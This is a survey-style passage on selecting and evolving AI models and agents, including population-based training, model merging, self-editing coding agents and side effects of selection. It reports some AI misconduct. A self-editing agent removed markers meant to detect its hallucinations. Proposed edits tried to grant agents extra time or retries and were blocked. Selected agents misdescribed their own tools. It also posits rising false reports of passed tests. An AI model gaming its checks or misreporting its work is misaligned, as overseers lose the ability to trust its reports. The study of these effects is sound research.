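| Tuned | Full PBPT | 77.59% | 78.12% | 77.03% |
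| Poor | Independent runs | 40.87% | 45.86% | 26.70% |
| Poor | Selection, no mutation | 70.07% | 70.47% | 69.68% |
| Poor | Full PBPT | 76.40% | 76.74% | 75.79% |

With tuned settings, selection mainly helped the weaker runs. The average rose by 2.2 points, but the best model improved by only 0.12 points, well within the variation expected by chance. A developer who needs only one model would discard the other seven, so PBPT would have almost no benefit for them here.

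With poor settings, the independent runs improved at first and then collapsed. Selection alone gained 29 points, compared with 36 for full PBPT. All eight runs had the same settings in the selection-only experiment, so selection could only exploit chance differences between them. But a failing run could also copy stored checkpoints from earlier in training, which probably explains much of the gain. Mutation added another 6 points by moving the settings towards better values. For example, the typical learning rate fell from 0.0001 to 0.000027, and the typical number of answers per puzzle rose from four to ten.

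The best run's results varied more on other benchmarks. Nemotron contains mathematics, science, programming and other questions, while in AppWorld, agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. One set of independent runs used identical tuned settings, and another started with the same varied settings as PBPT but had no further selection or mutation.

| Test | Independent, same settings | Independent, varied settings | Full PBPT |
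|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 78.00% | 77.43% | 78.12% |
| Nemotron | 56.81% | 60.01% | 62.03% |
| AppWorld, normal | 78.47% | 72.77% | 86.90% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 68.35% | 51.14% | 64.24% |

The gain on AppWorld's normal tasks is large, but on the challenge tasks the best of the identical independent runs beat PBPT's best. On Nemotron, the best score in a second PBPT population was 60.06%, about the same as that of the best independent run with varied settings. Most of these figures come from a single population, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. PBPT's advantage in the average was more consistent. The average went from 49.28% to 60.57% on Nemotron, and the second population averaged 59.76%.

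PBPT's advantage might come only from finding better settings, which a developer could then reuse without a population. To test this, Xu and colleagues combined the settings of the final Nemotron population into one fixed configuration, using the median for each numerical setting and a majority vote for each of the others, and trained eight new independent runs with it. These runs did better than runs with the original settings but worse than PBPT. So a developer can get some of the gain by reusing the settings, but the rest depends on something that happens during training.

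That something could be the changing schedule or the copying of weights. The final settings suit the end of training but may be wrong for the beginning. In another experiment, settings could change during training but runs never copied one another, and the average reached only 52.19%. This suggests copying matters a lot, at least on Nemotron. Replaying PBPT's full schedule in a new run, as Dalibard and Jaderberg did on ImageNet, would better separate the two explanations.

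### Merging finished models

PBT replaces all of a weak run's weights with a strong run's, while model merging combines weights from several models. The simplest merge averages each weight across the models. This can work for models fine-tuned from the same base, because their weights still largely correspond, but it usually fails for unrelated models.

A more flexible method first subtracts the base model's weights from each parent's. The differences form a task vector, which represents what fine-tuning changed. The merged model is

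base weights + λ₁ × (first task vector) + λ₂ × (second task vector) + …

where each λ sets how much of one parent's change to include. Parents often change the same weight in opposite directions, so merging methods may discard small changes, drop some at random, or keep only those with the majority sign. Someone still has to choose the λs and how much to discard.

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used selection to choose a recipe for merging models. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, and started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all with 7 billion weights and the same base model. Each recipe consisted of six numbers, two for each starting model. An evolution strategy tried 1,000 recipes, scored the model each one produced on 1,069 problems, and kept the best.

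On 250 new problems, the parents scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%. The same merging method with standard settings scored 35.2%, so the search made a large difference. Fine-tuning a parent on the same 1,069 problems gave 43.2% at best and sharply lowered its general Japanese ability. The merged model beat all three parents on both the problems and general Japanese ability. With only 250 problems, its lead over fine-tuning is about two standard errors.

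The parent models scored low partly because an answer counted only if its reasoning was in Japanese. One of the mathematics models gets 83.2% on the English version of the test, so merging combined two existing abilities more than it created a new one. This is still useful if no single model has both.

Akiba and colleagues also searched for new paths through unchanged layers, the successive stages of calculation in a network. A path might run through most of one model and then alternate with layers from another. This method scored 36.4% on its own and 55.2% when they used it to add layers to the merged model, which made that model larger and slower. The method was also sensitive to the order of the models, and the signals passing between layers needed rescaling.

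Scoring again uses the most compute, as *Model Merging* (2026) notes. Testing 1,000 recipes on 1,069 problems requires over a million answers. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next trial. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), it can find mixing proportions about as good as those found by evolution, with far fewer tests. Evolution has more of an advantage when the search includes choices such as the order of layers.

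People also have to choose suitable parent models. When Akiba and colleagues added eight irrelevant models, such as German and biomedical ones, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 40.8%. The merged models also inherited their parents' faults and sometimes gave incoherent answers. Merging is still easy to try, though. Sakana AI (2024), the company where the work was done, reports that the popular toolkit mergekit now includes the method.

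### Crossover and mutation in a population of models

Akiba and colleagues selected recipes, whereas Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) selected the models themselves over several generations in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model with 2 billion weights on ten kinds of material, then randomly mixed the resulting adapters to make a starting population of ten.

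In each of ten rounds, the program creates children from pairs of good models by crossover, which here means averaging their weights, with the better parent counting for slightly more. Mutation adds small random noise to a fifth of the weights in about a third of the models. The program then keeps the models that score highest on 200 examples of the new task and fills the remaining places at random, favoring higher scorers.

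An extended version, GENOME+, also moves each model towards the best in the population and away from the worst, and combines the answers of the top three models. On DROP, a test of reasoning about written passages, the best original model scored 30.4%, the basic method 35.3% and GENOME+ 47.1%. Zhang and colleagues describe the last result as a gain of 54.8%, which is relative to the original score and equals 16.7 percentage points. Without combined answers, which require running three models instead of one, GENOME+ scored 37.0%.

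They also removed one operation at a time to see how much each contributed. On average across three tests, choosing survivors at random lowered accuracy by 14.7% of its value, and answering with one model lowered it by 11.3%. Removing mutation lowered it by 4.7%, and removing crossover had the smallest effect, at 3.7%.

One likely reason is that averaging reduces variation. If two parents' weights are unrelated, their average has only half the variance of the parents. Genes don't blend like this, because a child inherits each one whole. Akiba and colleagues' recipe avoided some of the dilution because its λs added up to nearly 2, whereas those of an average add up to 1. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes another method, which exchanges sections of weights whose boundaries can move, chooses parents that seem to suit each other, and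 preserves different specialists by making models compete for limited resources.

Crossover also can't supply knowledge that no parent has. In one broad test, GENOME+ improved on the best original model by 24% on reasoning subjects such as mathematics and physics, but by only 6% on knowledge subjects such as law and history.

### Choosing how to run a population

Small populations lose diversity quickly. At the end of two experiments by Jaderberg and colleagues, every surviving run descended from the same initial one. This would eventually happen even if all runs were equally good. If each replacement copied one randomly chosen run over another, a population of N would all share one ancestor after (N − 1)² replacements on average. For eight runs that is 49 replacements, about six per run, and for forty runs it is 1,521, about 38 per run. Favouring high scorers speeds this up. Xu and colleagues'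 eight runs went through 82 replacements, so they were probably closely related by the end.

PBT did worse than random search on two of the four Atari games with ten runs, but did better on all four with twenty or more. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend 20 to 40 runs. Xu and colleagues made it harder for one run to replace another, which let them use only eight. Doubling the number of runs to sixteen raised their best test result from 79.36% to 80.96%, a modest gain for twice the compute. Part of that gain comes from taking the highest of more scores.

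The interval between replacements has to be long enough for a new setting to show its effect. Waymo evaluated its networks every 15 minutes, while PBPT gave a changed run at least 40 minutes and usually two more training steps. Shorter intervals mean that failing runs are replaced sooner, but they favour settings that help quickly and lead to more replacements based on noise. If the best settings take days to show their benefit, no convenient interval will be long enough, and a developer needs something like FIRE PBT or a schedule chosen in advance.

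Perturbing settings without replacing weights is probably the easiest way to preserve diversity. Niches preserve more of it, but they make the groups smaller. Stored checkpoints also help, and selection among agents often uses an archive of them. Diversity matters most if the developer plans to merge the final models or have them answer together, because closely related models tend to make the same mistakes.

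Independent runs are the better choice when good settings are known, training is stable and only one model is needed. They are also better for measuring how much results vary. On Nemotron with a larger model, test scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points among independent runs and 0.6 among PBPT runs. But PBPT runs copy each other, so they are not separate experiments, and a new PBPT population could differ from the old one by more than 0.6 points. If the main worry is collapse, it may be enough to save checkpoints and restart any failing run from its last good one. Nobody has compared this rule with PBPT, but the results for selection without mutation suggest it could provide much of the same benefit.

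## Selecting among agent designs, prompts and code

A language model used as the mutation operator can aim each change at a likely fault, whereas adding random noise or averaging weights changes a system without regard to what was wrong with it. A single edit by the language model can also be large, such as adding a new tool or making the agent test its work before it stops.

Most of this work keeps the model's weights fixed and varies only the prompts and agent code around the model, called the scaffold or harness. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that changing the scaffold is typically faster and easier to reverse, while changing the model gives slower but more stable gains.

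A fixed model makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement. The same model often writes the changes and performs the tasks, so a better score may come from selection or from knowledge of good agent design already in the model.

### Prompts and programs

*GEPA* (2025) introduces a method of the same name for improving prompts. A language model reads transcripts of an AI system attempting tasks, describes what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt. Reinforcement learning would reduce each transcript to a reward, which contains far less information about why an attempt failed.

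GEPA generates new prompts from a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on every task. A prompt with a mediocre average stays in the set if it does best on some tasks, and the model can combine its lessons with those of other prompts. GEPA beat the leading automatic prompt-writing method of the time by 12% on a set of competition mathematics problems. It also improved much faster than GRPO, which used 24,000 attempts, and finished with a higher score.

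AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs whose results a computer can score. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes its search for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) using fewer multiplications. Of 54 matrix sizes, it matched the best known method for 38 and beat it for 14. For 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers, it needed 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to speed up code that trains its own models. Meta has a similar system for the low-level code that runs on AI chips. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's system made production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours.

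In the multiplication problem, the developer wants the winning program itself, and its multiplications can be counted exactly, so its lead over the other programs isn't due to measurement error. Selecting an agent is harder because the developer wants to use it on tasks that aren't in the test.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own program. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It started with one simple agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and a file editor. Each round on SWE-bench had five steps.

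1. Choose a parent. The program draws an agent at random from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but never reach zero. An agent that scores 30% and has one child can therefore be a likelier choice than one that scores 40% and has five.
2. Propose a change. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and suggests one feature to add.
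3. Edit the code. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own program, which becomes the child.
4. Test in stages. The child tries 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140, for a total of 200.
5. Store the child. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

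Eighty rounds took about two weeks and raised the best score from 20.0% to 50.0%. Some edits improved the agent's tools, for example by letting it view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. Others changed how the agent worked, for example by having it make several attempts at a task and using a model to pick the best one.

These scores are from 2025. In 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues) started with an agent, running on an open model with 35 billion weights, that solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench before any selection.

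Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the starting agent wrote all the edits, so improvements in later agents could not improve the editing. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest version that could still edit code, so a bad edit held back all later versions. With the archive, the best agent's ancestors included two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

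The winner's advantage carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the winner 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The advantage also carried over to Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, where the agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% and the starting agent 14.2%. The benefit was smaller in the other direction, where an agent selected on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

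### What fifty tasks can show

When Zhang and colleagues ran the search on Polyglot, the selected agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to choose it and 30.7% on the full set of 225. The starting agent scored 14.0% and 14.2%, so the 50 tasks were not easier for it. If the selected agent passed the same 19 of those tasks again in the full test, it solved 50 of the other 175, or about 29%. Its improvement over the starting agent on the other 175 tasks would then be roughly 60% of its improvement on the original 50.

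The winner's curse could explain this gap, since a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points for an agent that solves 30% of them. The agent selected on SWE-bench did about as well on Polyglot, without any Polyglot search, as the Polyglot winner did on those other 175 tasks. So most of the lasting gain probably came from general repairs to the agent.

Small tests also discard good variants. On Polyglot, a child had to solve more than four of its first ten tasks to reach the larger test. An agent that solves 30% of all tasks would pass only 15% of the time if the ten were chosen at random.

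*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later repeated a similar search five times. The median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set. The final score on the 50 tasks was again about 7 points too high, but those tasks were also easier for the starting agent, so the gain was overstated by less than 2 points. A developer who tests only the winner on new tasks can't tell whether its earlier score was inflated by easier tasks or by luck, so it is worth testing the starting agent on them too.

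### Why the best scorer may be a poor parent

Selecting an agent as a parent differs from selecting a finished agent, because a parent has to produce good descendants rather than do well now. A high score may come from luck or from a specialised routine that leaves little to build on. An agent with a modest score but clearer code or better records of its failures may be easier to improve.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) used completed searches to measure the correlation between the score that had guided the search and the best average score that any of an agent's descendants later reached. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 for SICA, another coding agent that edits itself.

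They propose judging an agent by its whole lineage, which biologists call a clade:

lineage success = tests passed by the agent and all its descendants / tests taken by all of them

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its children pass 8 of 40, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its children pass 20 of 40. A has the better score, but A and its children together pass 28% of their tests, compared with 48% for B and its children, so B is the better choice of parent.

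This measure correlated with later success at 0.78 and 0.63, after Wang and colleagues removed the results that would have made the comparison circular. Part of its advantage must come from reliability, since a lineage has taken more tests than any one agent in it. A noisy score predicts little even when the true pass rate predicts a lot, so the low correlations for single agents don't prove that skill at tasks and potential for improvement differ greatly.

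The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the measure to choose parents. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the test record of the agent's lineage, and it breeds from the agent with the highest draw. An agent whose lineage has few tests has a wide range, so it still gets chosen occasionally.

It also tests agents one task at a time instead of giving each child a full set of tasks. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each, though the most promising get many more. It finally picks the agent with the highest pass rate on a cautious estimate, so three passes out of three don't beat 60 out of 100.

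With 800 tests and the same models, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the best from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computing was much clearer, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231. In a larger Huxley-Gödel search with 8,000 tests, the score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related set not used in the search, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, about the same as the leading human-designed agent with the same model.

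An independent experiment supports the warning about top scorers, with some complications. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, made four pools of four agents each and had every agent produce three children by the same procedure. In none of the pools did the highest scorer's children improve most on their parent. The usual selection rules picked the best parent 9% to 18% of the time on customer-service tasks in banking and 56% to 60% of the time on command-line tasks. A random choice would be right 25% of the time. The pools were small, and because the experiment measured improvement over the parent's own score, a parent with a score raised by luck was at a disadvantage.

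### Letting agents rewrite how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for turning test logs into a proposed change, and no agent could edit them. Fixed instructions work reasonably well for coding because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself, whereas getting better at reviewing research papers doesn't improve an agent's ability to edit itself.

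*Hyperagents* combines the part that does the tasks and the part that makes the changes in one program, and allows edits to both. People still control the tests and the rule for choosing parents, so this remains breeder selection. On new papers, the median winner after 100 rounds predicted acceptance by conferences with 71% accuracy. A hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

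The starting agent's score of zero exaggerates the improvement. The agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to use the right one. Random guessing in the right format would get about half the answers right if half the papers were accepted.

A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the editing part had improved. Zhang and colleagues took agents from earlier searches on paper reviews and robot training and used them on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. A new agent with only the evolved editing part gained 62 points in 50 rounds. An agent with only the evolved task-solving part gained 10, and an agent with neither gained nothing. The evolved editing parts had acquired a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped, both useful for any task.

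This inheritance seems to save time more than it raises the final score. When searches ran for 200 rounds and could keep changing the editor, those with inherited agents reached 64% and those without reached 61%, but the difference was again not significant.

### Comparing failures before editing

Earlier systems usually showed the editing model one failed run. Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine keeps that option and adds two more, in which the model compares one agent's runs on different tasks or two lineages' runs on the same task.

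If an agent fails a task that depends on five of its parts, any of them could be faulty. If it also fails a task that shares only one of those parts, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in the shared part. An agent from another lineage that solved the same task can also show what was missing. The model reads how that agent worked and writes its own version of the useful behaviour, rather than splicing the two programs together as in crossover. This avoids the dilution that comes with averaging.

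With 200 tests and 24 edits, this method raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench, it raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%. Each Polyglot search took 40 to 44 hours on eight high-end chips, and each SWE-bench search took 93 to 96 hours. The agent evolved on Polyglot also solved 26.7% of a harder set of programming tasks, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's winner.

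The size of the effect is still uncertain. The version without comparisons between lineages scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, although it could still compare an agent's own runs. The gap is about two tasks, so either comparing an agent's own runs adds little by itself or results vary a good deal between searches. Liu and colleagues note that expense limited how many searches they could repeat.

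### Judging variants before testing them

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts the typical cost of writing a new agent at 12 cents and the cost of testing it on 50 Polyglot tasks at $6. The paper's method, SIFT, first has a language model compare the new agent's full source code with the code of up to ten other strong agents, at about 4 cents per comparison. SIFT doesn't give the model the tasks or their results.

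A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a ranking. It gives each agent i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

chance that the judge prefers i to j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The search creates new agents from those that rank high on both the judge's list and the tests, and gives lower priority to agents it has often used as parents. It can use a promising agent as a parent while that agent's test is still running.

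With o3-mini, SIFT raised the full Polyglot score from 14.2% to 35.1%, and three repeats gave between 32.0% and 35.6%. Without the judge, the score was 29.8%. The paper gives the cost as $87 in one place and $150 in another, and puts earlier searches of this kind on SWE-bench at more than $22,000. The benchmarks and models differ, so these costs are only roughly comparable.

The most useful result comes from Terminal-Bench, the set of 89 command-line tasks. Fu and colleagues ran one search with the judge and one without, then tested the leading agents three times on the full set.

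| Agent | Score in the search | Average in repeated full tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Judge's favourite | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |
| Top scorer, search with judge | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Top scorer, search without judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |

Both top-scoring agents appeared to be 10 points better than the starting agent but were actually no better. The first one's main addition was a routine for checking its work, which was turned off by default. Its new command-line tool was also described as keeping its state between calls, but it restarted at every call. The judge identified both faults by reading the code. Across 20 agents, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with full test scores.

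This is much better than the near-chance performance of models on safety research proposals, perhaps because many faults in a program can be seen by reading it. But there was only one search of each kind, and the judge was a stronger model than the one doing the tasks, so some of the improvement came from using a better model. Reading the code also helps to catch cheating. In the Polyglot searches, the model proposing changes sometimes tried to give agents more time or more retries, and Fu and colleagues blocked these edits. Similarly, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent once removed the markers meant to detect its hallucinations.

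### What the gains owe to selection

With a strong model and a reasonable starting agent, the gains are often modest. *Beneath the Surface* compares four methods using GPT-5.4, with 20 rounds per search. It uses two starting agents, one whose internal code the search could edit and one where the search could change only the prompts and other outer parts. Each selected agent was tested eight times on every task. The table shows the change in average success, in percentage points.

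| Method | Banking, editable code | Banking, outer parts only | Command line, editable code | Command line, outer parts only | Cost per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +5.4 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.1 | $853–1,385 |
| HyperAgents | +5.2 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.7 | $723–1,176 |
| A-Evolve | −1.2 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 | $984–1,524 |
| GEPA | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.7 | −1.8 | $1,629–2,373 |

The eight passes varied enough that a change of less than about 3 points could be chance. All sixteen selected agents also lost some tasks that the starting agent had solved at least once. For example, HyperAgents' 5.2-point gain on banking came with 13 newly solved tasks and 10 lost ones. Eight of the eleven agents with higher average success cost more per attempt.

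Selection does contribute to improvement. In *Hyperagents*, the version without an archive replaced each agent with its child whether or not the child was better. The same model still wrote the edits, but there was no selection among them. This left only the transmission term of the Price equation, so harmful edits could build up. The median score on paper reviews stayed at zero. A longer search can also help. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), increasing the time from 24 to 48 hours and the rounds from 10 to 20 raised the scores of both models tested.

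Selection can only choose among the designs that the model proposes. *Harmony Harness* (2026) compared 137 agent programs from 34 runs and found that they fell into nine groups of near-duplicates, or 30 under a stricter definition of a duplicate. Language models can make large mutations, but most edits changed only the text or single statements and left the program's structure alone. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that showing the model the best earlier designs improved performance but reduced diversity, and that the gains rarely justified the cost.

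Much of the improvement may also come from removing obstacles to skills the model already has. With Liu and colleagues' starting agent, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, fewer than the 35-billion-weight model. With the evolved agent, it solved 75.0%. The model's weights had not changed, so the starting agent must have been limiting its performance. A developer who starts with a well-designed agent should expect a smaller improvement.

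A selected agent may also score higher because it uses more computation. An agent that learns to make five attempts and keep the best will score higher, but the original agent would too if it were run five times and the best attempt were kept. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates this effect from overfitting to the selection tasks, and finds that one or the other explains a large share of the gain in many settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes a useful comparison, in which the model spends its extra budget revising the agent separately for each task instead of searching for one design for all tasks.

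A simpler check is to give the starting agent the same budget per task as the winner, let it make several attempts, have a model choose among them, and run both agents on new tasks. If the starting agent does as well as the winner, the developer can get the same improvement without a search.

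## Checking what else selection has changed

A selected agent that really is better at its tasks usually differs from its ancestor in other ways. It may have become slower, wordier, or more likely to report that it ran a test when it didn't. A correlated trait is one that changes because it is linked to the selected trait, without being selected for itself. Bohren, Hill and Robertson noted in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* (1966) that artificial selection on one trait almost always changes others.

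### Predicting a correlated response

Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the standard formula for how far an unselected trait will move in one generation:

change in unselected trait = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is the selection intensity, h₁² and h₂² are the heritabilities of the selected and unselected traits, r is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the unselected trait. For exact copies of software, h₁ becomes the square root of the score's reliability, and h₂ × σ₂ becomes the standard deviation of the unselected trait's true values. This gives the earlier formula for the gain in a target, with r in place of validity.

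Selection has the largest side effects when it is strong, the score is reliable, and the variants differ a lot in an unmonitored trait that is closely linked to the selected one.

The Irish cattle-breeding organisation ICBF (2015) reports a genetic correlation of −0.3 between milk yield and fat percentage in dairy cattle. Selection that raises the inherited part of milk yield by one standard deviation should therefore lower the inherited part of fat percentage by 0.3 standard deviations.

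Suppose the twenty agents tested on 200 tasks each, with a reliability of 0.42, falsely report success on 20% of tasks on average. Suppose also that the rate of false reports has a standard deviation of 4 points between agents and a correlation of 0.5 with the true pass rate. The winner's rate will then be about 2.4 points above the average. A developer who compared the winner with its parent on 200 tasks each would probably miss this increase, because the measured difference would have a standard error of 4 points. But if the spread and the correlation stayed the same for ten rounds of selection, the rate of false reports would rise by about 24 points.

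The correlation has to be between true values, and the correlation between measured values can be misleading. In one of Walsh's examples, the selected parents are 10 units above average in one trait and 5 units above average in another, which has a heritability of 0.3. The second trait could rise, fall or stay the same in the offspring, depending on the genetic correlation, so it would be a mistake to multiply 5 by 0.3 and expect a rise of 1.5. A developer can make a similar mistake by measuring both traits on the same runs. If the answers that happen to be longer are also right more often, length and accuracy will be correlated even among identical copies. Measuring the two traits on separate runs avoids this.

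When several traits are linked, even the direction of selection on one of them can be hard to see. Walsh describes selected parents with 10 units less oil, 10 units more protein and 100 units more yield than average. Predicting each trait separately gives changes in the next generation of −4.5 for oil, 2.7 for protein and 35.3 for yield. Including the correlations changes these predictions to −13.6, 12.3 and 65.1. The same calculation shows that selection acted against protein, which rose anyway because of its links with the other traits.

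### Foxes and hens

The best-known case of correlated traits is the Russian fox experiment. In the late 1950s Dmitry Belyaev began breeding the least fearful of a group of farm foxes, starting with 30 males and 100 females. He and his successors selected about the tamest 10% of each generation, according to *Human Social Evolution*. Within roughly ten generations the foxes sought human contact, and the researchers reported floppy ears, curled tails, white patches and a longer breeding season. Many biologists concluded that selection for tameness alone produces the whole set of traits seen in domestic animals.

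Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute this. The foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had bred since the 1880s, and those animals already included friendly foxes, white patches and the occasional floppy ear. Lord and colleagues propose three tests for a correlated trait:

- Onset: the trait appears, or becomes much more common, when selection begins.
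- Frequency: it is significantly more common in the selected population than in an unselected one.
- Association: within the selected population, the individuals with more of the selected trait are also more likely to have the other one.

White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but they predated the experiment, and nobody had published evidence that tamer foxes were more likely to have them. The rates of late-rising ears hardly differed (0.23% and 0.17%). Both populations were also small enough for chance to cause large differences. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but considers the tests too restrictive. The dispute is hard to settle partly because nobody can rerun the experiment from the same founding foxes, whereas someone selecting among software variants could easily start again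 from the original versions.

A trait can also depend on who else is present. In the 1990s the poultry geneticist William Muir studied hens that shared cages and often injured or killed one another. Selecting the individual hens that lay the most eggs can favour aggressive birds, because a hen may lay well at her cagemates' expense. Muir instead selected whole cages of related hens by their joint performance. Deaths fell sharply within a few generations and egg production rose. The same could apply to AI agents that share a budget or a queue for computing time. An agent that scores well by taking more than its share would rank high individually but do badly in a test of whole teams.

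### Two markets for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested directly for correlated traits in AI agents. Each run had 20 agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before each question). In each of 25 rounds, all the agents got the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. The researchers turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so any working had to appear in the answer.

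Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and length was free. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. The program replaced each bankrupt agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the same model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model was given the payment rules or any feedback, so no agent could plan how to survive.

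There was also a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Any consistent change must come from the rewriting, so this condition measures the bias in the mutation operator, which is the transmission term in the Price equation, without selection.

The researchers ran each condition ten times. The table shows averages.

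| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

At first, agents lost money at about the same rate in both markets. An agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units a round in the accuracy market, and one that used 309 tokens lost 209 in the token market, so either would go bankrupt in about five rounds. To break even, an agent needed 80% accuracy in the accuracy market or answers of at most 100 tokens in the token market. The average agent in the token market was still losing money at the end, so replacements there stayed frequent.

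Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although accuracy had no price there. Average accuracy and average token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and about as strongly within each condition, so selection did not create the link. The model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers, and the prompts that used the fewest tokens ruled this out. One described the model as "a silent calculator", while prompts from the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check.

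The neutral condition changes how the other two results should be interpreted, because accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection. The rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.117), but it was before the correction (p = 0.039), and ten runs are too few to rule out a real bias. When asked to vary a prompt, the model may tend to make it more elaborate, which would help with arithmetic. A developer who saw only the accuracy market would credit selection with a gain of 57 points, but accuracy ended only 27 points above the neutral condition. In the token market, accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition, about twice its fall from the starting value, apparently because selection was working against the bias.

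These subtractions are rough. The neutral condition replaced more than twice as many agents as the accuracy market, so its prompts went through more rewrites and may overstate the bias from rewriting in that market. The comparison with the token market is more reliable because the replacement rates are almost identical. Final accuracy differed significantly from the neutral condition in both markets, and token use was significantly lower in the token market. Token use in the accuracy market was higher than in the neutral condition, but not significantly, so the increase could have come from rewriting alone.

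The experiment used one model and one kind of task. Pilgrim and colleagues chose that task because the link between written working and accuracy was already well known, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. The result therefore shows that pricing one trait can cause a large loss in another when the two are known to be linked, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. A market that charged for both errors and tokens would be a natural next test.

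### An earlier experiment without a neutral condition

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had already tracked cooperation over ten generations. In each generation, twelve agents played a game in which one player could give up part of its resources and the other received twice that amount. The agents knew a little about how their partners had treated others. After twelve rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies and scores.

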